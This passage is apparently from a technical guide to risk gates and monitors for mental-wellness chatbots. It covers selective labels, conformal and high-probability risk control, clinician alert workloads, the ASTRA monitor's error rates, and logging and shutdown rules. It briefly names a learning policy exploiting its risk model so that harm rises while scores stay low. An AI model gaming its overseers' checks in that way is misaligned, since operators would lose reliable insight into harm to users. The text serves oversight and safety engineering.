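The operator can check only some of the gate's decisions from its logs. If the gate allows an exercise and the user leaves in distress, the operator may find out, but if the gate blocks the exercise, the operator can't tell whether it would have caused harm. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. A bank has the same problem, because it learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them.

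When a gate triggers an intervention, no one can observe what would have happened without it. If the chatbot offers crisis contacts and the user is safe the next day, the contacts may have helped or the user may never have needed them, so a successful intervention can look the same as a false alarm.

Retraining the risk model on logged outcomes can make its scores worse. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with an example in which every applicant would repay and the population never changes. The lender's model has one parameter, which sets how much higher it scores a group making up 10% of applicants than it scores everyone else. If trained on data from all applicants, the model would score both groups the same. But the lender approves only the smaller group, so it sees only that group repay, and retraining pushes the scores as far apart as the parameter allows.

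An operator can at least use the logs to calculate a range for the harm rate without the gate. Suppose the gate allows 90% of proposed actions, and 2% of the allowed actions do harm. The blocked actions might all have been harmless or all harmful, so the harm rate without the gate would have been between 1.8% and 11.8%. If experts are confident that between 5% and 40% of the blocked actions would have done harm, the range narrows to 2.3% to 5.8%.

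Valdrighi and colleagues use such ranges in training, combining the real outcomes of accepted cases with a pessimistic estimate for rejected ones. They prove that each update stays within a limited distance of the update that complete data would give, and that this distance shrinks as the ranges narrow. In lending experiments, the method performed nearly as well as training with every outcome known. For a chatbot, though, the ranges would often come from expert opinion, and the proof does not hold if the experts are wrong.

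### Recovering the missing outcomes

An operator can run a new gate silently beside the live one, logging what it would do while the old gate stays in control. The operator sees outcomes only for actions the old gate allows, so a silent run can support a stricter gate but not a looser one. It also lets the operator count the alarms from a new triggering gate before anyone has to answer them.

The silent run has two other limits. The logged conversation follows the old gate's decisions, so after the first turn on which the two gates disagree, it no longer shows what would have happened under the new gate. And the most serious alerts, such as one for a suicide plan that the live gate missed, still have to reach a person rather than stay in a log file.

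The operator has to let some blocked actions through at random to learn how a looser threshold would perform. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states two assumptions under which outcomes from selected cases can give a precise answer about the whole population. Every kind of case must have a real chance of selection, and among cases that look the same in the records, selection must not depend on the outcome. A strict threshold violates the first assumption because actions above it never pass. Releasing a random share of those actions satisfies both assumptions, but only within the range of scores where the operator randomizes.

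For example, a gate with a limit of 0.10 could release 10% of the exercises that score between 0.10 and 0.12. If 1,000 exercises score in this range in a month, the gate releases about 100. If five of these do harm, the estimated harm rate for the whole range is 5%, about half the rate the scores predict. But with only 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, so one month is not enough to justify a looser limit. The estimate also doesn't cover exercises that score 0.30.

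The ethical limits on trials before launch also apply to releasing blocked actions to test the gate, and the possible harm must be mild. A person should not pick which actions to release. A reviewer who has spoken to the user knows things that the log omits, and if those things influenced the choice, the released cases would not represent the other blocked cases.

For actions too risky to release, the operator must rely on expert review. Reviewers can read a random sample of blocked actions, mixed with allowed ones, without seeing the gate's score or decision. Their verdicts show whether experts would have blocked the same actions, but not what would have happened to the users. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues barely agreed on the likelihood of harm, so reviewers need specific questions about each reply.

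A new threshold can need few labels if the rule for choosing it is cautious. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports a test that repeatedly drew small samples from 1,850 pairs of replies. When the threshold only had to perform well enough on the sample, the system lost more than two percentage points of accuracy in 40% to 50% of draws at every sample size. A rule based on a lower confidence bound cut this to about 5% of draws with 96 labels, and separate thresholds for the two datasets cut it to 0.6%. But all the samples came from the same pool, so the test does not cover a change in users. Rare harms also need many more labels, as the fixed-sample guarantees show.

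### Controlling risk while the policy learns

If the policy changes every week, collecting a new set of labels each time may be too slow. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the old labels. The operator doesn't know how users will react to an action, but does know how often the old and new policies would choose it. In the earlier example, the new policy suggests the exercise three times as often, so each logged exercise counts three times. This gives the new harm rate, 4.4%, before the policy goes live.

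Their method limits the ratio between how often the new policy takes an action and how often a policy already known to be safe takes it. A limit of two would hold the exercise to 20% of turns and the harm rate to 3.6%. The method uses the safe policy's data to choose a limit that keeps expected harm within the budget. It assumes that users' reactions to each action stay the same, and it has no data on actions the safe policy never took.

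As with conformal risk control, this guarantee is an average, so a particular update can exceed the budget. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim to keep the chance of exceeding it at or below $\delta$ in every round. Each round has five steps:

1. Update the policy and list the candidate settings, such as possible thresholds for the gate.
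2. Estimate each candidate's risk from past cases, giving more weight to cases that the candidate policy would be likely to produce. Add one imaginary case with the worst possible loss.
3. Add a safety margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate among all the candidates.
4. Choose a candidate whose estimate plus margin is within the budget. If there is none, use a fallback policy already known to be safe.
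5. Run the chosen policy and record each new case together with the policy that produced it.

The third step guards against choosing a setting whose estimated risk is too low by chance. To find the margin, Guo and colleagues randomly vary the weight of each case, 2,000 times in their main language-model test, and measure how much the estimates change. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds exactly only in the limit as the number of past cases grows.

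The question-answering experiment uses SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. A small language model proposes an answer, and a gate uses 47 features, including the model's confidence, to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. If the estimate is below the threshold, the system abstains. The aim was to keep errors to at most 10% of answered questions, with 80% confidence.

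Guo and colleagues ran the method on 11 successive versions of the model, starting with 512 labelled answers and adding 129 after each version. They trained a new gate for each version and used it to rescore all the old answers before choosing a threshold. Over 200 repetitions, the error rate stayed below 10% for every version, and the chosen threshold met the target more than 80% of the time. The tradeoff was that the method gave fewer correct answers than the competing methods.

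Another test used a form of Learn then Test that treats all past answers as if the current model had written them. This method stayed within the limit when it started with 512 or 1,024 labelled answers, but exceeded it in later rounds when it started with 4,096. With 4,096, nearly four-fifths of the labels available for the last version still came from the original model. A large stock of old labels can therefore make a threshold less safe if the operator doesn't adjust for changes in the policy.

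The experiment is easier than running a live chatbot in two ways. First, the 11 versions came from a training run that Guo and colleagues had already completed, so the model did not learn from the gate's results, although policies did in their smaller experiments on cancer diagnosis and stock selection. Second, and more importantly, the labelled answers came from the model before the gate acted, so the method had outcomes for answers that the gate would have withheld. A chatbot operator lacks those outcomes. The 80% confidence applies to each round separately, so a system that only just met it would exceed the limit in about two of 11 rounds.

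A system that always abstains has no error rate, because it answers no questions. Guo and colleagues count it as meeting the limit and report separately how often this happens. That is reasonable for a quiz, but a wellbeing chatbot that never intervened would also meet the limit while leaving users in danger without help. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) instead counts abstentions as a loss, and proves that always abstaining is then not the best choice if a more selective threshold also meets the risk limit. A chatbot operator should report how often the fallback is used alongside every harm rate, and include the fallback's own harm in the total.

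### How many alerts people can review

Each alert that a person reviews takes time that someone else may need. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested a chatbot with 125 adults for two weeks. An automated classifier, tuned for high sensitivity, flagged possible harm to the user, to others or from others. Ten participants (8%) triggered one alert each. Clinicians reviewed every flagged transcript within two hours, and none met the criteria for a phone call. The five transcripts flagged for self-harm covered topics such as panic attacks, the death of loved ones or feeling like a burden, and none contained suicidal thoughts.

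The researchers had excluded people who reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, people with serious mental illness, and people in psychotherapy. The absence of emergencies is therefore unsurprising and is weak evidence about a public chatbot. Even for similar users, ten alerts are too few to show that calls are rarely necessary, since the true share of alerts that need a call could be as high as 26%. The study reports reviews of flagged transcripts only, so it gives no miss rate. Graupensperger and colleagues, who work for the chatbot's developer, Spring Health, say the workload needs testing with higher-risk users.

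At the pilot's rate, 10,000 users would produce about 57 alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take clinicians about 14 hours a day. A team that could review only 40 alerts a day would fall behind by 17 a day, and after a week a new alert would wait about three days. The operator can sort the queue by risk, hire more reviewers, or respond to lower scores with a mild check-in that needs no review. Quietly raising the threshold to match the team's capacity would also shorten the wait, but the gate would miss more people in danger. Reviewers should also check a random sample of conversations without alerts so the operator can learn what the gate misses.

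Software can do part of the reading. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) describe their monitor, ASTRA, which uses GPT-5-Chat to check whole conversations for eight kinds of risky behaviour by the user or the chatbot. They tested it on 100 conversations invented by clinicians, in which about half of the risks were subtle. Accuracy ranged from 91% to 100%. The table shows five of the eight categories. Sensitivity is the share of real cases found, and specificity is the share of other conversations correctly cleared.

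| Behaviour | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| User shows thoughts of self-harm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| User shows thoughts of harming others | 97% | 94% | 98% |
| Chatbot responds badly to self-harm | 94% | 74% | 100% |
| Chatbot responds badly to thoughts of harming others | 98% | 93% | 99% |
| Chatbot is rude, repetitive or inappropriate | 91% | 68% | 99% |

The perfect scores in the first row come from only about 21 conversations with signs of self-harm and 79 without. The true specificity could still be 95%, which would mean about 500 false alarms in 10,000 conversations. The third row matters more to a gate's operator because it concerns harm done by the chatbot's own replies. ASTRA missed about a quarter of these cases, so an operator who relied on its count would underestimate the harm that the gate lets through.

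ASTRA made at least one error in 22% of the conversations, or in 9% when Szoke and colleagues counted only the four categories about self-harm and harm to others. The human raters worked from the same written instructions as ASTRA, which may have increased their agreement with it. Szoke and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for other models, or for the same model later, and that the study does not show ASTRA is ready for real use. A monitor, like a gate, can therefore become less accurate over time. An operator can check for this by running the monitor on the same labelled transcripts at regular intervals.

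### What to log and when to act

Many of these checks are impossible if the system records only the reply that it sent. For each decision, the log should contain the following:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The conversation up to that turn | Rescoring old cases with a new risk model |
| All candidate actions and their scores, including blocked ones | Seeing what another threshold would have done |
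| The threshold and the version of each model and policy | Tracing a change in harm to an update |
| The probability with which the system chose the action | Reweighting cases for a new policy or a random release |
| The action taken, and whether any handover reached a person | Finding alarms that led to nothing |
| The reviewer's verdict and the outcome, or a note that the outcome is unknown | Keeping unknown outcomes from counting as safe ones |

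Such a log includes very private messages. Deleting them early protects users but prevents rescoring, so the operator has to set a retention period and tell users what it is.

The operator should also decide before launch which signs call for action.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A new chatbot model, risk model, fallback or group of users | Set a new threshold on fresh labels before relying on the gate |
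| A sudden change in the share of blocked actions or alarms | Label a random sample before moving the threshold |
| More harm than the budget allows in a random sample of allowed actions | Tighten the gate at once, then recalibrate |
| Rising harm in labelled samples while risk scores stay low | Stop the policy from learning and check whether it exploits the risk model |
| Reviews that regularly miss their deadline | Suspend interventions that depend on review |
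| A serious harm that the intervention probably caused, or missing risk scores | Shut down the intervention |

Frequent checks produce false signals. If an operator tests for a rise in harm every day, and each test is independent with a 5% chance of a false signal, the chance of at least one false signal in 30 days is 79%. Routine checks therefore need a stricter standard of evidence, but operators should respond to a single serious harm without waiting for a statistical test.

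An operator shuts down an intervention by removing it from the list of candidates while keeping the triggering gate and a tested fallback running. If the operator switches everything off, a user in danger gets only the null action.
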